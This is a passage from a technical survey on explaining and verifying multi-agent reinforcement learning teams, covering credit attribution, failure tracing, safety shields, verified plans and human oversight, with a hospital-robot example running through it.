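All these methods need somebody to define the tasks in advance. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead summarises what the agents do at each stage. The program learns patterns from 1,000 recorded runs, divides the time into intervals, keeps the actions that at least two agents take in each interval, and merges repeats. For four tanks in the video game StarCraft II, the summary was that they kept away from the enemy, spread out, advanced, and then fired together at one enemy after another.

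The researchers tested this summary by having the tanks follow it as a fixed schedule, without the neural network. The tanks won 93.2 per cent of games, compared with 93.7 per cent for the network. When the researchers removed the spreading out, the tanks won only 19.8 per cent. Developers can use such tests to find which parts of a team's behaviour its success depends on.

A fixed schedule can work in that game because little in it is random. The paper gives no comparable result for its two more random tasks, and a schedule would fail in a corridor where people appear at unpredictable times. The program also drops any action that only one agent takes, so a summary of the hospital team would leave out a single robot driving into someone. The 31 people in the user study gave the explanations median ratings between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, but nobody tested their understanding.

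### Motion, rivals and safety requirements

Boggess and colleagues tested their methods only in grid worlds, where robots move from square to square. Real robots have *continuous control*, meaning they can choose any speed or steering angle within a range. The methods might still work if engineers can detect when a robot completes a task, but the explanations would leave out everything that happens between completed tasks. For example, a hospital team that passes patients slowly would have the same Hasse diagram as one that brushes against them at full speed, if both teams completed the same tasks in the same order.

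Detecting completed tasks may be difficult. The 2023 method assumes that a robot receives a positive reward only when it completes a task. If designers added shaping rewards for moving towards the ward, the program would count a completed task at nearly every step.

The methods also don't handle competitors well. The 2026 paper covers only cooperative teams. Earlier tests included foraging games with some competition, but the explanations still treat all the agents as one team. If another company's robots use the same lift, the hospital's robots may be unable to deliver before noon because the others always get to the lift first. An explanation based on recorded runs would be out of date as soon as the other company retrained its robots.

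Even agents on the same side can behave very differently. Veronese and colleagues compared the rules they had learned for two agents trying to keep an opponent away from a target. The two agents' rules differed in meaning nearly as much as opponents' rules did. The rules also kept changing after the agents' return had levelled off, so engineers need to produce new explanations if training continues, even when performance looks stable.

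The most important omission for a hospital is safety. The charts and diagrams show only tasks, so they leave out collisions. A user can ask whether the team could collect the medicines and then deliver them, but can't add that no robot may enter the operating wing on the way. In 2023, Boggess and colleagues left such "sequencing with avoidance" questions to future work.

The logic itself can express the condition. With G for "always", the question becomes

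P>0 [G ¬wing ∧ F (collect ∧ F deliver)].

However, the answer would be "yes" even if the robots kept out of the wing in only one run and entered it in all the others. The hospital's collision limit would need a formula like P≤1/365,000 [F contact] instead, and the 100 runs the researchers recorded for each team are far too few to check it.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) shows how a program can handle instructions about what to avoid. In its example, a language model translates a mission into temporal logic. The mission includes goals to reach within 30 seconds, obstacles to avoid and areas that are off limits until the vehicle reaches a certain goal. The program then calculates the starting positions from which the vehicle can complete the mission, and if the mission is impossible, it identifies for the operator which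 part makes it so. This would help a hospital find contradictory instructions before sending out robots. But the method only checks whether a vehicle could complete the mission, so a trained team might still enter the operating wing even when a safe route exists.

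## Tracing a team's results and failures to its members

If the hospital's robots share one reward, each receives the same 10 points for a delivery, even one that drove in circles the whole time. The shared reward trains them to work as a team, but it doesn't show which robots did the work. A manager deciding which robot to retire, or a developer deciding which one to repair, needs another way to find out what each robot contributed.

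Watching a team of robots can give the wrong idea of how much each one contributes. Suppose robot 2 stands in the lift doorway all morning while robot 1 carries medicines past it. Robot 2 looks idle, but without it the doors would close and the medicines would arrive late. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) found that the most successful robots in a simulated warehouse relied heavily on the action "do nothing". Waiting may have kept the aisles clear, though the study didn't test this.

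Other idle agents really are useless. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) trained six agents to harvest apples and noticed that one wandered without picking any. When they removed it, the team still earned about 450 points.

### Splitting the credit

Suppose robot A earns 4 points working alone, robot B earns 2, and together they earn 10. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the 10 points by imagining that the robots join the team one at a time. Each gets credit for what the total gains when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

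| | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 4 | 6 |
| B joins first | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

For n agents, the credit of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all the groups that don't include i, and v is the return a group earns. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The credits add up to the team's return, provided that an empty team earns nothing. An agent that never makes a difference gets 0. Reward decomposition divides a return by purpose, such as delivery or energy, whereas the Shapley value divides it by robot.

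A's credit is 6, but the team would lose 8 points without A, and A would earn only 4 alone.

The calculation requires a return for every possible group. Two robots can form four groups, counting the empty one, but ten can form 1,024 and twenty can form about a million. Each group also requires many runs, because chance affects the results. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sampled groups at random and compared the team's reward with and without each agent. With five agents and 1,000 samples per agent, this still took about ten hours on a desktop processor.

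The sampled values were tested on three simulated predators chasing a faster prey. When the predators were equally fast, the values differed from the exact ones by about 5 per cent on average and ranked the predators in the same order as the number of catches. The match with catches is reassuring but incomplete evidence, since a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without catching anything.

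Shapley values calculated this way are averages over many runs. Heuillet and colleagues point out that these averages can't explain a single run or action, so they wouldn't help a nurse who asks why tonight's delivery was late.

### What stands in for an absent robot

Most simulators can't remove an agent halfway through a run, so researchers leave it in place and replace its actions. The choice of replacement can change which agent gets more credit. Suppose "A alone" means B stands motionless in the corridor, where it gets in A's way, and A earns 1 point instead of 4. If the other figures stay the same, A's credit falls from 6 to 4.5 and B's rises from 4 to 5.5. B now ranks first, partly because it gets credit for not blocking the corridor.

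Heuillet and colleagues compared three replacements for an agent's action: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying another agent in the group. In the apple game, the credits from doing nothing and from copying differed by 73.1 points on average, most of what an active agent contributed. Random and copied actions did extra damage, for example by stripping trees until they stopped producing apples. The researchers recommend doing nothing where the simulator allows it.

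That recommendation fails for the robot in the lift doorway. If its job is to stand still, replacing its actions with "do nothing" leaves its behaviour unchanged, so it gets no credit. An engineer would have to remove the robot from the simulated building to see what it contributes.

### Cheaper measures

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, compared only the full team with the team missing one agent. At each step, their program makes a copy of the simulator for every agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing and the others act as planned. The *Agent Importance* of agent i is the average drop in the team's reward over T steps:

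(1/T) Σ_t (r_t − r_t without i).

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. Computing the exact Shapley value for a single step with 20 agents took about two hours.

With this shortcut, the robots' scores may not add up to the team's total. In the example of A and B, comparing the full team with the team missing one robot gives A 8 points and B 6. These add up to 14 instead of 10 because the method counts twice the 4 points they gain by cooperating. If either robot could earn all 10 points alone, both would score 0, although the Shapley value would give them 5 each. The zeros mean that either robot could be retired without losing points, but retiring both would end deliveries.

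Agent Importance also uses only the reward from the same step as an agent's action. A robot therefore gets no credit for moving a bed out of the corridor five minutes before the delivery.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested the measure in a warehouse game and a foraging game, each with four agents. The measure correlated strongly with the Shapley value and with individual rewards that the agents had not seen, although the Shapley value ranked agents a little more consistently. When three foragers had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the measure ranked them correctly. Both games give rewards as soon as an agent collects food or delivers a shelf, so they suit a measure that ignores delayed effects.

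In a StarCraft-like battle, the measure gave some marines much lower scores than others of the same type. According to Mahjoub and colleagues, the best strategy requires some marines to die early, after which they can't earn anything. An agent can therefore score low even when its sacrifice is part of the winning plan.

The diagnostics in the study by Khlifi and colleagues describe how agents learn and act rather than what they contribute. *Policy entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over actions, *update divergence* measures how much its policy changes between training updates, and *task switching* counts how often it uses each action. In the foraging game, these measures suggested that one training algorithm, MAPPO, had settled on a poor policy for over a million steps, while a simpler one, MAA2C, kept exploring and performed better. In the warehouse, the action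 counts showed that the more successful agents often chose "do nothing", which the less successful agents had not learned to do. These findings can help a developer decide what to investigate, but the foraging diagnosis came from a single training run, and the study did not test whether changing the suspected cause improved performance.

### Importance at each moment

An agent's importance to its team can change from one step to the next. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at every step with a method called EMAI. The method trains a "masking agent" for each original agent. At each step, the masking agent decides whether to replace its partner's action with a random one. Masking agents earn a bonus for every action they replace, but training also pushes them to keep the team's return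 close to its original level. They learn to leave alone the agents whose actions matter, so a low probability of masking indicates high importance. EMAI needs each agent's observations and actions but not its network.

To test EMAI, the researchers randomised the action of the agent it rated most important at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random. EMAI scored highest on all seven tasks, which covered StarCraft battles, football and navigation, and beat the three other methods by 11 to 118 per cent. In the largest battle, with 27 agents, the other methods did about as well as chance or worse.

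The rankings also helped improve the teams. The researchers replaced the action of the agent ranked most important with one from a similar moment in a successful run. In a football counterattack, this raised the average reward by 1.44 with EMAI's rankings and by at most 0.07 with the other methods' rankings.

Chen and colleagues did not compare EMAI with Shapley values or Agent Importance, and their main test used the same random actions as the training. EMAI measures how much an agent could disrupt the team rather than how much it helps. A hospital robot parked beside a fire door might score highly because a random move would block the door. The training also penalises any change in return, up or down, so a robot whose usual actions hurt the team could appear important. In a survey of 36 people, 75 per cent thought EMAI's choices matched their intuition and 58 per cent thought it helped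 to identify flaws, but the survey did not test whether they understood the team better.

All these measures need a reward. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl et al., 2025) presents a method that uses only the agents' policies. In the paper's introductory example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and a second player becomes more certain of going through the opening. The method credits the first player with that increase in certainty. If the second player's choice between two routes went from 50–50 to 95–5, its uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to about 0.29, and the first player would get about 0.71 bits of credit.

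This measure rewards helpers that other measures miss, but more certainty isn't always good. In a game of tag, approaching predators made their prey more certain of what to do, probably because it had to flee, even as its prospects got worse. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that increased certainty can reflect either a helpful or a harmful contribution, and suggest using knowledge of the task to tell which.

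### Finding the first agent to fail

Finding where a failure began requires the record of the run in which it happened. Suppose robot 3 misreads a doorway and drifts slightly left. Robot 1 swerves sharply to avoid it and blocks the corridor. An alarm that detects unusual behaviour may identify robot 1 before robot 3, because robot 1's behaviour changed more.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, call the agent where the failure started "Patient-0" and look for it in two stages. The first checks how sensitive each agent's policy is to small changes in its observation o. For the action a that the agent currently prefers, the program calculates

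J(o) = −log π(a|o),

which is near 0 when the agent is sure of its choice. The program then changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the new J with a straight-line prediction from the gradient:

remainder = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η].

For example, suppose a robot gives waiting a probability of 90 per cent, so J is about 0.11. The gradient predicts that a slight change in a sensor reading will raise J to 0.12. If the probability of waiting instead falls to 60 per cent, J is 0.51 and the remainder is 0.39. A large remainder means that a tiny difference in what the robot observes could change what it does. The program learns the normal range of each agent's remainder from runs without faults, then flags the first agent to leave its range as the most likely source of the fault.

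The second stage checks whether another agent caused the suspect's abnormal behavior. It uses a critic that estimates each agent's return from the actions of the whole team. The gradient of this estimate shows how strongly agent j's action affects agent i. The curvature along the gradient shows whether the effect speeds up or levels off as j's action changes further. Working back from the alarm, the program adds up how abnormal the remainder was for each of the other agents, counting only the steps at which that agent's effect on the suspect was speeding up. Recent steps get more weight. The agent with the highest total becomes the new suspect, and the search continues until no agent further back had a noticeable influence.

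In one run with five agents, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 triggered the alarm at step 7, and the second stage traced the disturbance to agent 3.

They tested the method on Simple Spread, in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, and on a StarCraft battle with three units on each side. They used two training algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. The "corrected" column covers only cases in which the first alarm came from an agent further down the chain:

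| Task | Algorithm | First stage right | Corrected | Right after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The reported accuracy of 88.2 to 99.4 per cent comes mostly from the first stage, since the second adds 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points. In StarCraft with MADDPG, the second stage reduced the share of wrong answers from 16 to 11.8 per cent, removing only about a quarter of the errors.

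The planted faults may also have been easier to find than real ones, because the researchers made one agent take its worst action. Comparing each agent's logged action with the one its policy preferred might have identified that agent immediately, but the study didn't compare the method with any alternative. The accuracy figures also cover only runs with a planted fault, so they don't measure how often the method would flag a robot when none is faulty.

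A separate experiment tested whether the critic's estimates of influence were right. The researchers disturbed the same agent once when its estimated influence on a teammate was high and speeding up, and once when it was low and not speeding up. The high-influence disturbance made the teammate unstable for longer in 71 to 82 per cent of pairs in Simple Spread, but in only 54.5 to 59.7 per cent in StarCraft, where chance would give 50 per cent.

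Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure has a single source. If a faulty software update disturbed every robot's sensors at once, the program would still look for one Patient-0. The program also needs access to the networks, a critic that accurately reflects how the agents affect one another, and well-chosen alarm thresholds. It detects instability in a policy, so it might never flag a robot that drives steadily and confidently into a visitor.

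### Contribution, cause and responsibility

Suppose robot B leaves a trolley across a corridor one evening, and robot A swerves round it and hits a visitor. A still has the higher Shapley value, 6 to B's 4, but that value measures its average contribution to the return, so it doesn't show whether A was to blame for the collision.

The usual first test of whether an action caused an event is to ask if the event would have happened without it. If B had left the trolley elsewhere, A would not have swerved. If A had stopped, it would not have hit anyone. Both actions count as causes under this test, even though an alarm would flag only one robot as the first to fail.

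The test becomes harder when agents react to each other. In an example from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022), a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. A leading definition of causation allows the test to hold the assassin's action fixed. On that definition, the bodyguard helped cause the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Under the paper's definition, which accounts for what each agent knew when it acted, only the assassin caused the death.

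Such tests also require replaying the same evening with the same chance events, including the visitor stepping out at the same moment. Two models can predict the same collision rate but differ on whether this collision would have happened if B had acted differently.

In this literature, *responsibility* is measured in degrees, according to how much an agent's actions mattered to the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity and would have done it at the second if the first had passed. Saving the victim means changing both decisions, so an established method gives the assassin a responsibility of only 1/2, compared with 1 if there had been no backup plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the formula so that an agent can't reduce its responsibility by being ready to do the same harm again. In their tests on a card game, correcting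 for the problems they had found in existing definitions of cause changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that no single method of assigning blame is best, because the properties people want in a method conflict with each other. A hospital should therefore choose its method before an accident, when nobody yet knows whom it will favour. Whichever method it chooses, the calculation covers only the robots in the model, and not the engineer who never trained robot A on blocked corridors or the manager who approved the evening shift.

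## Explaining the safety of a team, including one with human members

Two of the hospital's robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. Each follows a rule never to move into an occupied space. When one empty space remains between them, both robots find it free, move in and collide, although neither has broken its rule.

An engineer might add a second rule requiring each robot to wait whenever another robot is within two spaces. Two robots that meet in the corridor would then both wait indefinitely. Nobody would get hurt, but the robots would block the corridor, and a bed couldn't be pushed through. Testing each robot alone in the corridor would reveal neither problem.

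*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) defines safety for both individual agents and the team. Each agent's own state must be safe, and the team must also avoid a separate list of unsafe combinations of states. A combination can be unsafe even if each agent's state is safe on its own. For example, a location may be safe for one drone but not for several at once. For a team working in a hospital, the list would need to include blocked corridors as well as collisions.

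### Two scaling problems

Checking the whole team at once becomes impractical as the team grows. If nine robots can each be in 100 positions, the team has 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, joint states. A program that checked a billion states a second would need about 32 years. Including people in the model would add even more states.

Checking the robots in pairs takes much less computation. Nine robots form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, each with only 10,000 joint states. But if each pair has a collision risk of up to 0.001 per shift, the engineer can conclude only that the risk of at least one collision is at most 36 × 0.001 = 0.036. The true risk may be much lower, but the engineer can't tell from the pairwise results. To show by this method that the team's risk is below 0.001, the engineer would have to show that each pair's risk is below 1 in 36,000. With fifty robots there are 1,225 pairs, and the limit for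 each falls to about 1 in 1.2 million.

Even the figure of 0.036 is valid only if the engineer calculated each pair's risk with the other seven robots present. A model of robots 1 and 2 alone leaves out cases where robot 1 swerves to avoid robot 3 backing out of a doorway and hits robot 2. Pairwise checks also miss breaches that require three robots, such as three robots in a row blocking a fire door when any two would leave room to pass.

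### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields from single agents to teams. Its *centralized shield* receives every robot's state and intended action. If the joint action could lead to a safety breach, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few robots' actions as possible.

To build the shield, a program combines the safety requirement, written in temporal logic, with a coarse model of the environment. For two robots in a single row of spaces, the model needs to include only the distance between them and their possible moves. The program then finds every state from which the shield can prevent a breach forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield keeps the team within those states. This guarantee is not probabilistic, but it holds only if the coarse model includes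 every way a breach can happen.

On four small maps with two robots, the shield prevented all collisions, including during training, but larger penalties for collisions did not. With one standard learning method, the robots kept colliding, but on two of the maps they learned to avoid collisions by giving up on their targets.

Every robot has to report its state and intended action to the shield at each step and wait for a reply, so a hospital would need a plan for when the wireless network fails. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of robots, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a centralized shield for more than two robots on these maps.

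The shield's corrections are easy to misread. When two robots are about to enter the same space, stopping either one prevents a collision, and the choice may be arbitrary. If the shield stops robot 2, it is accurate to say "Robot 2 waited because the two would have collided." Saying "Robot 2 gives way to robot 1" describes a rule that may not exist, and a nurse who believed it could wrongly predict which robot will stop the next time they meet.

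### Dividing the shield by area

To handle more robots, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the map into areas and built a *factored shield* for each. To cross a border, a robot needs one shield's permission to leave and the next shield's permission to join. Without both, it stays where it is. Each robot communicates only with the shields for its own area and the one it is trying to enter, but neighbouring shields have to coordinate on each crossing.

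The factored shields also guarantee that no collision occurs in the model. In two simulated tasks with four agents, too many for a centralized shield, the agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other.

Waiting at borders can slow the robots down. On one map with two robots, the average reward was 74 with the centralized shield and 38 with the factored ones. The researchers also had to choose the areas by hand. Dividing the shield by area works well for collisions, because each happens in one place, but no single area's shield could enforce a hospital-wide limit on how many robots are away from their chargers.

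### Shields that work without communication

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one, and each can enter or wait. The only unsafe combination is for both to enter. But if each robot has its own shield, which must ensure safety whatever the other robot does, neither robot may ever enter.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use an example of this form and describe two earlier approaches to the problem. A 2022 method by Melcer and colleagues starts with one safe joint action and allows each agent more actions as long as every combination stays safe. It could let robot 1 enter while robot 2 waits, but would then have to rule out the reverse. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling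 (2024) order the agents and let each agent's shield rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. This suits a line of cars, each following the one ahead, but not two robots that depend on each other.

Adalat and colleagues instead give each agent an obligation, such as "robot 2 waits", and call the full set a *contract*. A program checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety requirement, that each agent always has at least one allowed action, and that every combination of allowed actions meets all the obligations. Because robot 2's shield makes robot 2 wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter. The robots don't need to communicate while they work, as long as each can determine its allowed actions from the contract and what it has observed.

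In one of their tests, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Separate shields have to allow for the door-holders leaving at any moment, so they keep the runner out of the doorways. Under the contract, the door-holders' shields keep them on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

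In three of the six test environments, including this one, no ordinary set of separate shields could enforce the chosen requirement. Where ordinary shields worked, agents using contracts earned more reward, and nearly as much as agents under a centralized shield. The program finds contracts by testing candidates, and in the largest tests it considered up to 12,001 and certified up to 390. During training, another program tries the certified contracts and favours those that earn the agents the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so no agent relies on an obligation that another has just dropped.

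Contracts are also promising as explanations. "The runner may go through because the others cannot leave their plates yet" is short and gives the actual reason the shield permits the move, but it doesn't explain why the runner's policy chose to go. Contracts can't yet express a limit such as 1 collision in 365,000 runs, because obligations that involve probabilities are still future work.

### When the robots cannot see each other

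A robot that can't see round a corner may be unable to tell which actions are safe. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) built shields for agents that see only nearby spaces and can't communicate. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has seen, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

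They tested a cautious and a permissive design on small grids. The table shows results for a grid of 16 spaces, nine of them filled by obstacles, with agents that choose at random from their allowed actions:

| Agents | Range of view | Shield | Collision | No safe action to offer | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 spaces | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
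| 2 | 2 spaces | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | Blind | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 space | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 space | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 spaces | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise any of these shields as having no collisions. But the cautious shield mostly keeps the agents where they are. In 41.4 per cent of runs with three agents that see one space, the permissive shield reaches a point where it can't guarantee that any action is safe. A hospital would need to know what its robots do when that happens. Extending the view by one space reduced the figure to 2.2 per cent, so better sensors may help more than a better shield.

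An assessor can get these failure rates before anyone trains a policy. Yang and Yoshida use a model checker to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the shield will fail, whatever the agents do.

### Verifying a plan before training

Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, reduces the number of joint states by verifying a simplified plan and then training the agents within it. The method, Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, has four stages:

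1. An engineer lists the team's goals and safety limits, and the states, actions and risks that affect them.
2. The engineer builds a simplified MDP from this list, in which rooms or patrol points replace exact positions.
3. A model checker finds plans that meet the limits and offer the best trade-offs between the goals.
4. An expert chooses a plan, removes every action that would depart from it, and trains the agents with the actions that remain.

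In a case study based on inspections of nuclear power plants, two simulated robots had to visit eight points at least three times each while saving battery. Two of the points were in a radioactive area, and the limit on the probability of damage was 10 per cent. Over five training runs of 300 episodes, the risk for robots trained with the plan stayed at about 7 per cent. Robots trained without the plan repeatedly exceeded the limit, even late in training and with a penalty for damage in their reward. However, the robots with the plan saved less battery for roughly the first 200 episodes.

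Riley calculated the 7 per cent by giving each exposure to radiation a probability of damage and adding these up over an episode, not by counting damaged robots. The steady result confirms that the robots kept to the plan, but it doesn't show whether the assigned probabilities were right.

The simplified model also leaves out the space between patrol points, so it can't rule out a collision in a doorway between them. The number of combinations it has to cover still grows quickly as robots are added. Two robots at eight points, with up to three recorded visits to each point, have about 4.2 million combinations, and nine robots would have nearly nine trillion.

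An operator can follow the plan, unlike a shield's table, because it lists the moves in order and names the robot that makes each one. On another map, the team had two light robots and a heavier one with better protection from radiation. The model checker sent the heavy robot almost exclusively to nearby radioactive points and gave the long journeys to the light ones. The risk mostly stayed between 8 and 15 per cent, against a limit of 20. An operator who asks why the heavy robot never goes to the far end of the building can get a correct answer from the plan. Each robot's learned policy still determines how it moves from one point to the next.

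### Decision trees in place of the networks

Engineers can also replace each agent's network with a decision tree. Trees trained separately may work together poorly, because each one learns to work with expert networks but then has to work with other imperfect trees. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a method called HYDRAVIPER.

As with a single agent, the program first fits a tree to each network's recorded actions. Then it runs the trees, records the situations they get into, labels them with the actions the networks would take, and fits new trees. Running the trees matters because their mistakes can lead to situations that the networks never encountered.

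To account for teamwork, the program gives more weight to moments when the team's joint action matters most. A moment's weight is the average value the team's critics assign to the networks' joint action, minus the value of the worst joint action the team could take. Every agent in the team learns from the same weighted sample. After 100 rounds, the program uses further test runs to choose the best set of trees.

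The researchers limited the trees to four tests in a row, so no tree has more than 16 leaves. They compared them with the networks on two navigation games and two simulations of real roads, in which each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction:

| Task | Agents | Measure | Networks | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | 3 | Penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 144.5 |
| Guarding targets | 2 | Reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 7.7 |
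| Cologne traffic | 3 | Queue (lower is better) | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt traffic | 7 | Queue (lower is better) | 23.0 | 19.8 |

The trees were clearly worse at covering targets, where their penalty was 18 per cent higher. They were clearly better in Ingolstadt, and the differences in the other two tasks were within the margin of error. One of the Ingolstadt trees first checks how many cars are waiting to turn left out of a side street. If there are few, it mostly manages the traffic on the main road. A traffic engineer could follow this rule, although Chen and colleagues did not test the trees on users.

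They suggest that trees are easier to verify than networks, but their experiments measure only performance and computing time. Verifying the trees would not verify the networks they imitate, because the two can behave differently. The Ingolstadt trees, for example, produced shorter queues than the networks, so they can't have been behaving in the same way.

Even close agreement between the trees and the networks would not make a safety proof about the trees hold for the networks, so the proof protects patients only if the trees control the robots. If a tree and a network choose the same action 99 per cent of the time, they still differ about six times in a 600-step run, and any of those differences could lead to a collision. For a team of nine, if the disagreements were independent, all nine trees would match their networks in only 91 per cent of steps.

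Engineers would also have to verify the trees together, because agents that are safe individually can still interact dangerously, as when two safe robots collide in a corridor. Seven trees with 16 leaves each have up to 268 million combinations of leaves, even without modeling traffic. Seven is the largest team that Chen and colleagues know of for this kind of readable policy, while researchers have used neural networks to control 2,510 traffic lights at once.

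### When a member of the team is a person

No shield can block a nurse's actions. Engineers can require the robots to be safe whatever the nurse does, but the robots may then have to stay at their chargers. Alternatively, engineers can assume that people behave in certain ways, such as never stepping out in front of a robot within its stopping distance. Part of the safety case then depends on people who may never have heard of the assumption. The staff need to know which assumptions about their behavior the robots' safety depends on.

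Someone who may have to take over needs to know that the robots will soon need help, how much time is left, what each robot will do if nobody acts, and which controls still work. The reasons for the problem can usually wait. If a nurse needs three seconds to notice an alarm, five to read the screen and two to press the stop button, and the robot needs another two to stop, the warning has to come at least 12 seconds before the robot must be stationary. If two robots raise the alarm together and the nurse deals with them in turn, the second robot's warning has to come at least 19 seconds ahead, because reading the first robot's screen and pressing its button takes seven seconds.

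If warnings can't come early enough, the robots need a safe default, such as stopping. Engineers have to check the default for the whole team as well as for each robot, because nine robots that all stop at once may block a fire door.

Taking over one robot can also make another one unsafe. If robot 1's shield relies on robot 2 to wait outside the narrow passage, a nurse who steers robot 2 into the passage by hand breaks that contract without knowing it exists. The screen should show which robots depend on the one the nurse is about to control, or the other robots should switch to shields that assume nothing about that robot.

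*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) studies what people need to know about the AI agents they work with. The thesis distinguishes transparency (disclosing information) from explainability (clarifying it). For example, a screen that shows "robot 2: risk 0.3" is transparent, but a nurse reading it may not know what to do.

In experiments with simulated teams, the effect of such information depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other. Verhagen also found initial evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust an agent when they act jointly with it. This suggests nurses would learn more about a robot's limits by moving beds with it than by watching it from a desk.

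The thesis also covers *meaningful human control*, the idea that people should remain in control of morally important decisions and responsible for them. With the help of experts, Verhagen developed a way to evaluate this control that focuses on traceability, or how far an outcome can be traced back to a person who understood the situation and their role in it. The evaluation combines objective measures with people's own judgements.

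Verhagen then used this method in an experiment on morally sensitive situations, in which the agent chose whether to leave a decision to the person. People preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. For the hospital, such an explanation might be "if robot 1 goes to ward A first, the insulin for ward B will be 20 minutes late".

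People can accept responsibility without having control, though. A nurse who has two seconds to answer after reading about the late insulin may feel responsible for a decision that the robots have in effect already made. An evaluation should therefore also record whether people had enough time to change the outcome and whether they did.

Involving people in larger decisions can give them more time. Verhagen designed a firefighting robot, TEAMS, for buildings where smoke makes it hard to steer by camera. The robot proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The operator can judge a destination in the time it takes to drive there, whereas steering needs constant attention. Verhagen lists the thesis's focus on pairs of one person and one agent as a limitation, so the results may not carry over to a nurse who supervises nine robots.

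### Which methods guarantee safety and which explain it

| Method | Does it guarantee the team's safety? | Does it explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized and factored shields | Yes, if the model is right | Only which actions they changed |
| Contracts | Yes, if the model is right | Yes, why an action is allowed |
| Shields for limited views | Yes, while they have a safe action to offer | Hardly |
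| Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning | Yes, for the risks in a simplified model | Yes, which robot goes where |
| Decision trees | Only if engineers verify them together and let them control the agents | Yes, each agent's choices |
| Explanations for human teammates | No | Yes |

Contracts and Riley's verified plans come closest to doing both for a team of robots. Each covers only part of what the team does, and their developers measured risk and reward but not whether people understood the obligations or the plans. None of these methods does both for a team that includes people. The guarantees hold only while every member stays within its allowed actions, and nobody can force a person, such as a nurse in a hurry, to do that.

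## Checking that explanations are accurate and that users understand them

An explanation can be wrong about the robot, or it can be accurate and still mislead a nurse, so the hospital needs a separate test for each problem. Engineers can test fidelity on a computer by comparing the explanation with what the policy does. Testing understanding should come second because it requires human participants.

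### Testing fidelity

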